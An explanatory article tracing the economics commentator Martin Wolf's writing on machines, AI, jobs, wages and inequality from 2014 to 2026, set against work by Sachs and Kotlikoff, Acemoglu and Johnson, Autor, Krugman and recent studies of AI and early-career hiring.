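# Martin Wolf on AI, jobs, wages and inequality

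## Martin Wolf and his earlier writing on machines and work

Martin Wolf is a British journalist who has been chief economics commentator at the Financial Times since 1996. He studied economics at Oxford, spent ten years at the World Bank and joined the paper in 1987. The New York Review of Books has described him as probably the most influential economics commentator in the English-speaking world. Policymakers read him partly because he has worked among them. He sat on the Independent Commission on Banking, which advised the British government on bank reform after the 2008 crisis, and he says he knows every significant central banker. He argued for free markets and globalisation until the late 2000s, then moved back towards Keynesian economics, which gives government spending a larger role. His views on machines and work have also changed. He was writing about them by February 2014, well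 before the public had generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, code or images on request).

### The economics his columns assume

Automation is technology that takes over tasks people used to do. Augmentation is technology that makes workers more productive at their tasks or gives them new tasks. One product can do both. For example, software that drafts contracts may augment a senior lawyer and automate most of what her junior did.

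Pay depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output a firm gets from one more worker. If a tenth baker adds £150 of bread a day, the bakery gains by hiring him only if his wage is below £150. If a new oven then lets nine bakers make everything the shop can sell, output per baker goes up, but the tenth baker is worth almost nothing to the firm. Average productivity and the marginal product usually rise together, but the first can rise while the second falls.

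The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers; the rest goes mainly to owners of capital. Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Bivens and Mishel (2013), in *The Pay of Corporate Executives and Financial Professionals as Evidence of Rents*, give the example of top athletes, many of whom would keep playing for much less because their next-best job pays so little. A patent also creates rent by keeping competitors out, which lets the owner charge far more than the product costs to make.

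A general purpose technology, such as electricity, changes most of the economy. Firms can take decades to reorganise their work around one, so weak productivity figures in the early years are hard to interpret.

### The diagnosis of 2014

Wolf discussed *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in two columns in February 2014. They argued that the first age of machines multiplied muscle and that the second would multiply intelligence. In the first column, which The Irish Times reprinted, Wolf began with the old puzzle that information technology was everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson and McAfee replied that the statistics miss a lot, including free services such as Wikipedia and new products such as the iPhone, which nobody could buy at any price before June 2007. Wolf found it quite plausible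 that digital technology had raised welfare, and even output, far more than the official measures indicated.

Wolf himself worried about distribution. The information age had coincided with stagnant median incomes, wider inequality among earners, a shift of income from labour to capital and growing long-term unemployment, and he thought it "must, to some extent, have caused" them. He listed several possible explanations without ranking them. One was winner-take-all markets. A digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so the best search engine can serve the whole world, and a rival that is only slightly worse gets very little. Another was rent from intellectual property, and his example was the gap between what Google's search algorithm cost to develop and what it is worth. He also named fast productivity growth in manufacturing, technology that favours the highly skilled, globalisation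 and financial liberalisation.

According to Bivens and Mishel, labour compensation fell from 69.8 per cent of US household income in 1979 to 60.3 per cent in 2007, as income shifted towards capital. That shift explains only 2.6 points of the 9.8-point rise in the top 1 per cent's share of income. The rest came from concentration within each kind of income, as the best-paid took a larger share of pay and the largest owners took a larger share of capital income.

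Wolf attributed to the book the prediction that all this was only the beginning, and that computers would take over routine brainwork, middle-income jobs would hollow out further, and a tiny group would pull away from everyone else. He agreed that people had reason to be disturbed, above all because a vast inequality of power would make a mockery of democratic citizenship. The evidence for the hollowing-out is weaker than his column implied. In a passage carried by Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that David Autor, the economist most responsible for the idea, had found no such polarisation of US jobs in the 2000s.

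Wolf included a broader objection from Mishel in his second column, *Enslave the robots and free the poor*, which the same Irish paper reprinted. In the Economic Policy Institute's *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, Mishel argued that executive pay and the growth of finance could account for two-thirds of the rise in incomes at the top. In the underlying figures, households headed by executives or finance workers accounted for 67 per cent of income growth for the top 0.1 per cent, but 58 per cent for the top 1 per cent.

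These figures show who got the money but not why. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought technology was behind executive pay as well, because it lets one manager oversee far more people and one firm win a far larger market. Bivens and Mishel attributed the same pay to economic rent. Between 1978 and 2012 the pay of American chief executives rose 876 per cent, more than twice as fast as the stock market, while the hourly compensation of ordinary private-sector workers rose 5 per cent. They also cited research in which executives gained as much from luck as from performance. They called their evidence suggestive, since rents can rarely be observed. Wolf conceded that technology had been a factor in the past but had not determined the outcome. He thought it could matter far more in future.

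To describe that future, Wolf cited a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, which put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk from automation. Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations computers could technically take over, perhaps within a decade or two, and did not predict how many jobs would go. They thought low-paid work was the most exposed, along with transport, office support and production, and highly skilled work the least. Estimates of job losses have since ranged from 9 to 47 per cent, according to The Jordan Times' *The AI road to serfdom?*, which puts their figure at the top of the range. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Forecasters who rate whole occupations find far more jobs at risk than those who rate the separate tasks within them, because most jobs mix tasks a machine can do with tasks it can't. Wolf cited the figure without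 testing it, though he made his conclusion conditional.

### Robots and later generations

The gloomiest argument Wolf considered came from the American economists Sachs and Kotlikoff. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012) describes an economy in which everyone lives for two periods. The young have only unskilled labour to sell. They invest part of their wage in machines and their own training, and live off both when old. When machines get better at unskilled work, the old gain at once because they own the machines and have the skills. The young earn less and so invest less. The next generation then starts work in an economy with fewer machines and skills, which lowers its wages further.

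Whether unskilled wages fall in the first place depends on substitution. Let ε_ML measure how easily firms can swap machines for unskilled workers, and let ε_SN measure how easily they can swap skilled labour for what machines and unskilled workers make together. Let θ be skilled labour's share of income. The unskilled wage falls when

ε_ML > ε_SN / θ

In the paper's worked example machines and unskilled workers are perfect substitutes, which guarantees the fall. Machines suddenly become ten times as efficient, with these results:

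| | Before | When machines improve | One period later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled wage | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Total output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |
| Lifetime welfare of those then young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Only the generation that is already old when the machines improve comes out ahead, with lifetime welfare of 11.22. The others are worse off, even though output settles higher than it started. In the model, later generations consume much less in youth than their ancestors did (about 1.0 against 2.55) but more in old age (about 20.6 against 13.0), so their total lifetime consumption is higher. They still count as worse off because the model weights youth and old age equally, and each further cut to a small income reduces welfare by more than the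 last.

The result also depends heavily on policy and the model's assumptions. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that taxing the lucky generation and giving the proceeds to the young leaves every generation better off than before. In a follow-up paper, *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that harm is more likely when people save little. In some versions of their model, small innovations impoverish later generations while large ones enrich them.

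Wolf called Sachs and Kotlikoff's argument ingenious but found other dangers more plausible. Layoffs could cause a large shock, the market wage of unskilled people might fall far below a socially acceptable minimum, and robots, together with other new technologies, might make incomes far more unequal than they already were. He didn't explain why he found these more plausible, but they clearly require fewer assumptions. All of them can follow from the first step of Sachs and Kotlikoff's story, the fall in the value of unskilled labour, without savings drying up over several generations (in a real economy, companies, governments and foreigners save too). Wolf also rejected the idea that any of this was inevitable. He saw techno-feudalism, an economy in which a few technology owners hold most of the wealth and power, as a choice, because who gains from a machine depends on institutions, and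 he wanted governments to redistribute.

### The sceptical article of 2015

A year later Wolf was less enthusiastic about the technology itself. *Same as It Ever Was*, his article in the American journal Foreign Affairs, relies on growth rates from the economist Robert Gordon, which the blog Let's Talk Books and Politics reproduced in *Evaluating the Future—and Managing It* (2015). US output per worker grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1891 to 1972 and by 1.4 per cent from 1972 to 1996. Growth matched the earlier rate from 1996 to 2004, when the internet and email first arrived, then fell to 1.3 per cent from 2004 to 2012. Output per worker doubles in about 30 years at 2.3 per cent growth, but takes about 54 years at 1.3 per cent.

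Wolf had also changed his mind about the uncounted benefits of digital products. In 2014 he thought they might be large enough to matter. In *Same as It Ever Was* he granted that they existed but argued that official figures had always missed such benefits, and had missed far more when running water, electric light and the telephone were new. He asked who really cares about the internet next to flushing toilets. His comparison is a good argument against the idea that mismeasurement explains the slowdown, but a weaker guide to what later machines might do. Michal Szudejko (2015), who summarised the article for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, complained that its conclusions rested more on assumptions than on systematic evidence.

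The article repeated the 2014 worry about distribution almost word for word, and its two halves are hard to reconcile. Afflictor's *Who Really Cares About The Internet When One Considers Clean Water*, another blog post, raised the question of how automation fits with slow growth in output per worker. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, each remaining worker should be producing a lot more. Wolf acknowledged that the combination was perhaps paradoxical.

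### People and horses

Three years later, Wolf (2018) had a possible answer, drawn from a lecture by Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, which he discussed in *Work in the age of intelligent machines*. Turner assumed that machines would eventually do most present jobs better and more cheaply than people, and that the only open question was when. In the meantime, Turner suggested, automation could itself hold down average productivity by moving people from well-paid sectors with fast productivity growth into badly paid ones with slow growth, such as personal care and retail.

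In an invented example, 100 factory workers each produce £50,000 of goods a year. Automation then lets 50 of them make the same amount, and the other 50 become carers who produce £20,000 each. Output per factory worker doubles, but total output rises only 20 per cent, from £5 million to £6 million, because half the workforce has moved to much less productive jobs. The column, which also appeared in Spanish as *El trabajo en la era de las máquinas inteligentes*, offers some support from official forecasts. Of the ten fields expected to add the most US jobs between 2014 and 2024, eight paid below the national average. Turner added that a growing share of talent goes into contests over existing income, such as lobbying, trading and tax law, and that owners of digital monopolies and city property collect large rents.

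Wolf opened his 2018 article, which the asset manager Ostrum reposted in the original English, with a question about the longer term: "Will human beings become as economically irrelevant as horses?" The comparison goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief and concerns marginal product. A horse could pull as much in 1930 as in 1900, but an extra horse became less valuable to a farmer with a tractor, until it was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had already replied, in a 2015 essay available from the Philadelphia Fed, that people, unlike horses, can choose to prevent their own irrelevance. Wolf's answer was similar but darker. Slow growth with rising inequality seemed to him incompatible with stable democracy and likely to end in plutocracy, populist autocracy or some mixture. In the more distant future, he thought, an owning elite might keep crowds of cheap human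 servants for the pleasure of dominating them, or people might share the abundance and learn to value work less. He returned to the comparison in May 2023, in *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence*, noting that Britain had 3.3 million horses in 1900 and has about 75 per cent fewer now.

In January 2025, after hearing the heads of two leading AI companies speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Wolf wrote *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think*. He now thought that workers with trained but largely routine intelligence were exposed, a different group from the low-paid workers at the top of Frey and Osborne's list. He still feared techno-feudalism, so his concern about distribution remained, but he was less sure of his earlier view on productivity. His 2015 article had mainly claimed that new technologies would raise productivity only modestly. He recalled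 that it had made an exception for machines that surpass all human intelligence, in which case everything would have to change. He wrote of the main claim: "The next few years might at last prove me wrong."

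## How AI could change jobs and wages

Wolf developed his argument about generative AI and work over several pieces from 2023 to 2025. He argues that as machines do routine thinking cheaply, employers need fewer people trained mainly for that kind of thinking, such as legal assistants and junior analysts. Many of these people are graduates, and most are middle class. In his account, they lose income and status, and their anger changes politics.

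### From routine thinking to political anger

In his May 2023 column, Wolf took his numbers from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank forecast that year that generative AI might add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in US labour productivity, though the timing was uncertain. If that lasted ten years, output per worker would be about 16 per cent higher than otherwise. The bank also thought AI could automate 18 per cent of work worldwide, and more in rich countries. In the United States, office and administrative jobs, law, architecture and engineering were the most vulnerable, and construction, installation and maintenance the least. Wolf concluded that AI would mainly hurt well-educated white-collar workers, and that the middle and upper-middle classes risked moving down.

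By January 2025 Wolf was describing a possible "sharp fall in demand" for people with trained but largely routine intelligence. He presented this as one outcome among several, and cited a 2023 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger in which AI might raise productivity only modestly, or might raise it enormously and disrupt society. In the same column he proposed testing for machine genius by seeing whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1906 could come up with Einstein's general theory of relativity. His argument about jobs doesn't depend on the result, because few jobs require that kind of genius.

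Wolf's political argument is that redundant people, unlike redundant horses, don't disappear. "They have votes, too", he wrote in 2023. In a recorded conversation with the Nobel Prize-winning economist Paul Krugman in June 2025, he explained who these voters might be. About 5 per cent of his generation went to university, compared with 40 per cent in Britain now, and he thinks the share rose because professional and clerical jobs multiplied. If those jobs become scarcer, many educated people will have worse lives than they expected, in societies that are already discontented. The two men's main precedent was the Luddites, who attacked new textile machinery in early 19th-century England and were among the most skilled workers in their trade. One precedent is limited evidence, and Wolf didn't say how large the losses would have to be to change an election.

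### The case for calm

Much of the conversation, which Krugman later posted as *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, was about why things might turn out fine. New jobs have always appeared. Wolf said that about 40 per cent of British workers were in industry in the 1950s and about 10 per cent are now, yet a larger share of the population has a job. Krugman said that the United States produced more coal in 2000 than in the 1940s with 85 per cent fewer miners. Some places suffered and a way of life vanished, but there was no mass unemployment.

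Change may also come slowly. Electricity took about 40 years to transform the economy because factories had to be rebuilt first. A steam-powered mill was a cramped building of perhaps six storeys, stacked above a single engine to limit power loss. Electric motors let owners spread the work over one large floor, but this required a new building, often in a different place. Steam was also slow to lift overall growth because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy, according to an article in the IMF's magazine (2025).

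Neither man was sure that AI would follow this pattern. Krugman thought companies were rushing to install it before anyone had shown that it was useful. Wolf pointed out that a firm can ask a chatbot the questions it used to ask a law clerk or a middling consultant without rebuilding anything. If so, the jobs he worries about could disappear long before AI raises productivity much.

In what David Autor calls the "China shock", the sudden collapse of many manufacturing businesses hit particular towns very hard. Wolf relayed Autor's reassuring point that AI's effects should be spread over the whole country, as those of computers were, which makes adjustment easier. Krugman suggested New York and London as possible exceptions, because so many people there work in finance. The wider spread is good news for towns but helps legal assistants less, since they can't escape by moving to another city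 if their whole occupation is shrinking.

Krugman even saw a chance that AI could increase equality by making office skills less scarce. He grew up on a street where plumbers lived beside middle managers like his father, and he wondered whether AI might bring back that kind of neighborhood.

Early in the conversation, Wolf had argued the opposite case as devil's advocate. If machines did most analytical work and robots kept improving, he suggested, the marginal product of a very large part of the labour force might end up barely above subsistence, because "we don't really want them for anything". Krugman agreed that this was possible but doubted it because it had never happened before. History may be a poor guide here, though. Farm workers who lost out to machinery could eventually move into factories and offices because people were still better than machines at much of the work there. In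 his 2023 column, Wolf had cited a study by Autor and co-authors which found that innovation creates new kinds of work only where it complements existing jobs.

### How wages could fall without mass unemployment

Even workers with a low marginal product can stay employed if wages are free to fall. Suppose a town has 50 legal assistants, who earn £35,000 a year, and 50 gardeners, who earn £25,000. AI then becomes able to do a legal assistant's job for £10,000 a year. Law firms will no longer pay a person more than that for the same work, so the assistants try gardening, which Wolf told Krugman he had more or less convinced himself was the safest job in the world. But the people who most wanted a gardener already have one, and an extra gardener is worth less to everyone else. If all 100 people find work only when the wage drops to £16,000, unemployment is zero but average pay has fallen from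 £30,000 to £16,000. Although no machine can do their job, the original gardeners have lost more than a third of their income.

If the town had a minimum wage of £20,000, households would hire fewer gardeners and some people would have no work. So the same fall in the value of labour can lower pay in one country and cause unemployment in another.

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, gives a different reason for low wages, one that could apply even if AI replaced no workers. Data centres absorb huge amounts of capital but employ very few people. Money invested in them is no longer available for houses and factories, which need far more workers for each dollar invested. He therefore expects the AI boom to slow wage growth, and conceivably to reduce real wages (what pay will buy), but probably not to cause mass unemployment.

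The example of the gardeners leaves out prices. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that price changes and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers, but only if the machines vastly outperform them. An AI that is slightly cheaper than a legal assistant replaces her but barely changes legal fees. If it is a hundred times cheaper, fees could collapse, and clients would have money left over for things that still need people, such as gardening.

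### How fast it could happen

In June 2025 Wolf and Krugman both questioned how much AI would matter. Krugman wondered if it was like the craze for putting "blockchain" in company names. He thought AI was bad at common sense and could write basic code but presumably not the most sophisticated kind. Those doubts soon became outdated. A year later Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, called AI "certainly not a passing fad", though he still thought nobody knew what it would do to the economy. By then the AI company Anthropic was reporting that it delegated a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

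Wolf wrote three columns on AI that month. The first, *A guide for the perplexed on AI*, asked whether the technology was a boon, a bane or a bubble. Some bubbles, he wrote, leave something useful behind, as the railway booms left tracks and the dotcom bubble left fibre optic cable. Others, like the South Sea bubble, ruin some investors and change little. He tentatively concluded that the market was bubbly but AI was real. He found the latest models impressive, especially as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. He also cited soaring earnings at the chipmaker Nvidia and a Peterson Institute for International Economics analysis suggesting that AI had already produced a large hidden rise in US output. If he is right, a crash would probably delay AI's effects on jobs but not prevent them. With ChatGPT's help, he listed AI's main benefits and dangers, including far higher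 productivity and mass unemployment, and called both lists entirely plausible.

The third column, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, cites two very different estimates of how much AI could affect jobs. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, concluded in 2025 that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3 per cent of employment was in the most exposed group. Wolf remarked that this did not seem a huge disruption. The technology investor Vinod Khosla was certain that AI would do 80 per cent of the economically valuable work in 80 per cent of all jobs, sooner than most people believe.

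Both figures could be right, because they measure different things at different times. The 3.3 per cent figure for 2025 counts people according to how far generative AI could affect their occupation. It covers the whole world, including poorer countries where fewer people do office work, and doesn't predict how many will lose their jobs. Khosla was predicting how much work AI will actually do in some later year. If every job contained the same amount of work, his figure would come to 64 per cent of all work (0.8 × 0.8). His prediction is only as reliable as his judgement about where the technology is going, and neither figure allows for new jobs.

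Wolf thinks scepticism about the speed and scale of the change is justified. He cited the long delay with electricity and his colleague John Burn-Murdoch's finding that AI was producing many more apps without a matching rise in their use. Yet he agreed with Khosla that governments must prepare, because "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency." Preparing for a shock that comes late or never comes wastes some effort, but a government that waits for proof may not have time to act. Wolf also became more pessimistic. In June 2025 he asked about a collapse in the value of labour as a devil's advocate. A year later he wrote in his own voice that there was "a good chance" AI would in time devastate the labour market.

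### What the data on hiring and pay show so far

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, which serves roughly one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP's records for millions of people up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a 16 per cent relative decline for the young workers, using a smaller dataset.

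This fits the first part of Wolf's argument fairly well. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and the declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks. Where they mainly use it to assist workers, employment is flat or rising. Politis reports in *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* that the fall is also larger in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind people can write down and teach. That is close to what Wolf means by trained but routine intelligence. But his warning also covered experienced people who do such work, and so far they have kept their jobs.

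It is less certain whether AI is the cause. Critics have blamed higher interest rates, excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and remote work. The gap remains when the researchers control for interest rates and remote work, and when they leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* therefore presents its results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

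In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu used the government's household survey to compare unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. The rate had not jumped on any of these comparisons. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised it by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The two American studies measure different things, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead adds to the gap in the payroll data but isn't unemployed.

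*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matched an official Danish survey of technology use to a register of every wage payment in the country. By late 2025, employment in firms that first used AI in 2023 was 11 per cent lower, relative to its previous trend, than in firms without AI. The firms using AI had mostly hired less and had not laid people off. Employment in their AI-exposed occupations was 25 per cent below trend, against 7 per cent in their other occupations. The entire effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people for the effect to show in national employment. Firms' adoption of AI explained only about a quarter of the job losses in industries exposed to AI.

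The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) is more doubtful that AI is to blame. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, he cites another Danish study, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations. This is compatible with the central bank economists' result, since small firms can cut their hiring without accounting for much of a national decline. Leigh also cites an Australian government report which found that entry-level employment there had mostly held up. AI can also make beginners more valuable. When more than 5,000 customer-support agents received an AI assistant, the whole group solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 per cent more. An employer might respond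 by hiring more beginners, or might find that it needs fewer.

All these studies describe the effects of AI that is already out of date. The Danish firms started with the tools of 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems on a standard software test that year and 71.7 per cent in 2024. Such systems have improved a great deal since.

Pay has changed less than hiring. Neither the American payroll data nor the Danish register shows firms cutting wages in response to AI. But these studies could miss the kind of fall in wages that the gardeners suffered, because a graduate who settles for a worse job in another field doesn't appear as a pay cut at the firm that never hired her.

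Wages are weak across the US economy. Unemployment was only 4.1 per cent in August 2026, yet hourly pay had risen just 3.1 per cent in a year. Bernstein (2026), in *August Jobs*, expected this to be the fifth month in a row in which pay lagged behind inflation. Wolf's devil's advocate would predict this combination of low unemployment and falling real wages. But the puzzle from Wolf's 2015 article applies here too, because Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the August Jobs Report*, saw little evidence of the productivity boom that large-scale automation should bring. Two other explanations don't require such a boom. Krugman's is that data centres draw investment away from industries that employ more people, and a simpler one is that inflation rose and pay has yet to catch up.

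## Automation, augmentation and "Power and Progress"

Economists usually expect higher productivity to raise wages eventually. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, call this belief the productivity bandwagon. Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress* (2023) summarises a June 2023 lecture in which Acemoglu gave the usual reasoning, that firms try to hire more workers and raise wages to get them. In the book he was presenting, published that May, he and Johnson argue that higher productivity raises wages only if technology raises the marginal product of labour and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gain.

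### When higher productivity raises pay

A hypothetical factory shows how the bandwagon can fail. It has 100 workers, pays each of them £150 a day and makes 1,000 units a day, worth £20 each after the cost of materials. The 100th worker adds eight units, worth £160, which is just enough to justify her wage. The factory then installs machines that let 40 workers make 1,200 units a day, tripling output per worker from 10 units to 30. But the machines now limit output, so a 41st worker would add perhaps one unit, worth £20. The factory has no reason to hire her or to raise the other 40 workers' pay. Wages fall from 75 per cent of the £20,000 the factory earned each day to 25 per cent of £24,000.

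If the factory had instead bought better tools that let an extra worker add 25 units, worth £500, employers would want more people and might bid up their pay. But if the factory were the only employer in town and there were no union, it could go on paying £150 and keep the difference, which is why Acemoglu and Johnson add the condition about power.

They are especially critical of "so-so automation", which replaces people without raising productivity much. If the 60 redundant workers cost £9,000 a day and machines that do the same work cost £8,500, the owners gain £500 a day and the workers lose £9,000 in wages. Society gains hardly any new wealth to create other jobs.

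Acemoglu and Johnson don't think technology has to develop this way. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans explains their view that AI need not be used mainly for automation, but will be if workers have no say in the choice. The Irish Times (2023) describes the book's "vision oligarchy" as an elite that uses its prestige to shape how people think about technology and then tilts the economic rules in its own favour.

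### The evidence from industrial Britain

The book's main historical case is the British textile industry. According to the review in the IMF (2023) magazine, Acemoglu and Johnson write that new machinery failed to raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years, while hours grew longer and conditions in the factories and cities were horrible. In an April 2026 interview, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Acemoglu said that weavers, who were skilled workers, lost about two-thirds of their earnings once power looms came in.

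The pattern then reversed between 1840 and 1900, when British wages rose by more than 120 per cent and productivity by 90 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson credit technologies that created new work, such as the telegraph, and workers who organised to demand better pay and conditions. They give a similar account of the three decades after the second world war, when new industries and strong unions helped to raise labour's share of national income.

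The economics writer Noah Smith disputed much of this history in *Book review*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He thinks early industrial wages may have grown slowly simply because productivity did. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that between 1770 and 1820 real wages rose about 12 per cent and output per worker about 16 per cent. Profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, while labour's share hardly changed.

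If Crafts is right, the average British worker did benefit from rising productivity, but very slowly. That is a serious problem for the book's best-known example, although the average worker could have gained even as the weavers were ruined.

Smith also notes that wages rose quickly in China and Bangladesh as they industrialised with descendants of the same textile machines. One possible explanation is that a poor farm worker gains by moving to a mill, while a skilled weaver loses when the mill takes her customers. This would save part of the book's argument, but it also means that nobody can tell whether a loom is good or bad for workers without knowing who will use it and what they would otherwise be doing.

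### New work since 1940

Wolf took his own framework for these questions from a study by David Autor, also of MIT, with Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. They identified new types of work using the US Census Bureau's index of job titles, which the bureau updates as new specialities appear. They separated automating from augmenting innovations by comparing the wording of patents with descriptions of occupations. A patent counts as automating if it resembles the tasks people perform in an occupation, and as augmenting if it resembles what the occupation produces, since it may then improve the product or extend what workers can offer.

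As Wolf reported in May 2023, they found that most people now work in specialities that have appeared since 1940. Much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations until 1980, and after that mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Over the past four decades, automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while augmentation has not increased it any more strongly. Wolf did not find this very encouraging, especially as productivity had grown only modestly since 1980.

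These findings make his worry about AI more serious than the column suggested. Much of the well-paid new work since 1980 has been in professional occupations, where he expects AI to do the most damage. If he is right, AI could replace people in existing jobs and also weaken the main source of good new ones. The study covers earlier technologies, so it can't show whether this will happen.

### Can anyone steer technology?

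Acemoglu and Johnson want to redirect innovation towards tools that help workers. Their last chapter has more than a dozen proposals, including breaking up the big technology companies and reforming academia. They would also subsidise technologies that raise the labour share. The machines in the invented factory would not qualify, since they cut labour's share from 75 to 25 per cent. But they accept that it is hard to tell automation from other uses of digital technology, and Acemoglu and Johnson call a tax on automation impractical for now.

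Smith's main objection is that the labour share shows what a technology has done only after firms have adopted it. Experts would have to guess the effects of inventions that don't exist yet, and their record is bad. For example, some predicted that AI would replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. He also found no case in the book of a government or union pushing a company towards a different technology for the sake of its workers. According to the book, American unions in the 1960s asked for training on the machines that employers had already chosen.

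The effects of a technology can be hard to judge even after it is in use, as research on robots shows. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the United States. Smith lists six later studies that mostly link automation with more jobs, including one of Spanish manufacturers and one of Japanese companies over 40 years. Studies of companies can mislead, because a firm with robots may grow by taking customers from rivals, who then lay people off. But another study on his list covered whole local labour markets and still found that advances in automation usually increased employment.

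Acemoglu defended his evidence in July 2026 in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published by Conversations with Tyler as *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). He said he was not against automation, which spares people back-breaking work, but that dozens of papers showed it lowering the labour share within firms or industries. Cowen replied that the US labour share had fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent once stock given to employees was counted as pay. Acemoglu agreed that the picture for whole economies was more complicated, and that a lower labour share need not mean lower wages. Much of the dispute over robots comes from confusing employment, wages and the labour share. For example, a company can hire more people while its labour share falls, if its profits grow faster than its wage bill.

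As an example of choice, he also said that Japanese, South Korean and some German carmakers redesigned jobs and created new tasks for their workers when they brought in robots, while American companies did not. This is good evidence that the same machine can be used in different ways. It doesn't fully answer Smith, though, because the companies made the choice themselves. Smith had already noted that Japanese manufacturing wages have been falling since the early 1990s, though Japan's long stagnation could also explain that.

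Smith would rather let companies innovate freely and use wage subsidies, funded by taxes on income from capital, or stronger collective bargaining to raise labour's share. A wage subsidy also gives employers a reason to look for technology that makes workers more valuable, without officials having to identify it in advance.

### The case for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu wants what he calls pro-worker AI, which gives people information and expertise so that they can do new or more sophisticated work. For example, a nurse might safely take on some tasks that now need a doctor. According to MIT News, he told the Financial Times that developers should focus on reliable information that raises the marginal productivity of different kinds of workers, and put less effort into human-like conversation.

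He told Cowen that he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker and forbid the rest. He said change has to begin with the ambitions of technology companies and entrepreneurs, and public policy should support it. He went further in September 2026, writing in Prospect's *The case for working class liberalism* that a consensus that AI "can and must empower workers" mattered more than specific policies.

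This avoids the panel of experts that Smith objected to, but it doesn't address incentives. Autor said in the April interview that companies want to make things, and would be just as happy to make them without workers if they could. An entrepreneur may admire pro-worker AI and still find that customers pay more for software that cuts their wage bill. Smith's subsidy would at least change that incentive.

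Acemoglu and Autor agree that AI could be used in a pro-worker way. Acemoglu thinks this needs a complete change in the industry's focus, and he described Autor as more hopeful that good jobs would result from whatever the companies do. Autor wasn't sure he agreed with that description. He expects call centres to keep a few specialists, on better pay, for the problems AI can't handle, so AI would augment their work while automating the other jobs.

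Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, shows in theory that AI can increase inequality even when it makes low-skilled workers better at some tasks, if it creates no new tasks for them. Customer support is a possible example. If each agent solves 15 per cent more problems an hour and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs about 13 per cent fewer agents. Acemoglu expected AI to raise inequality less than earlier automation had, because it affects groups more evenly. But he expected it to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

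How much workers could gain also depends on how much AI raises productivity. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu estimated a total rise of about 0.55 per cent over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. This is much smaller than the extra 1.5 percentage points every year in the Goldman Sachs forecast that Wolf used, although that forecast measured labour productivity. Acemoglu told Cowen that he would now raise his 2024 estimate, though not radically. Models had advanced faster than he expected, while practical applications had spread slowly.

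### What Wolf has said about Acemoglu and Johnson

Wolf has published few comments on the two economists. MIT noted that *Power and Progress* topped his list of the best economics books of summer 2023. That doesn't mean he accepts its argument, because he recommends books he disagrees with. His list from the end of 2023, *Martin Wolf on his best economics books of the year*, included Johan Norberg's defence of free markets, though he called what Norberg says "far from entirely true". It also included *Techno-Feudalism* by Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, and Wolf left open whether its proposals made sense.

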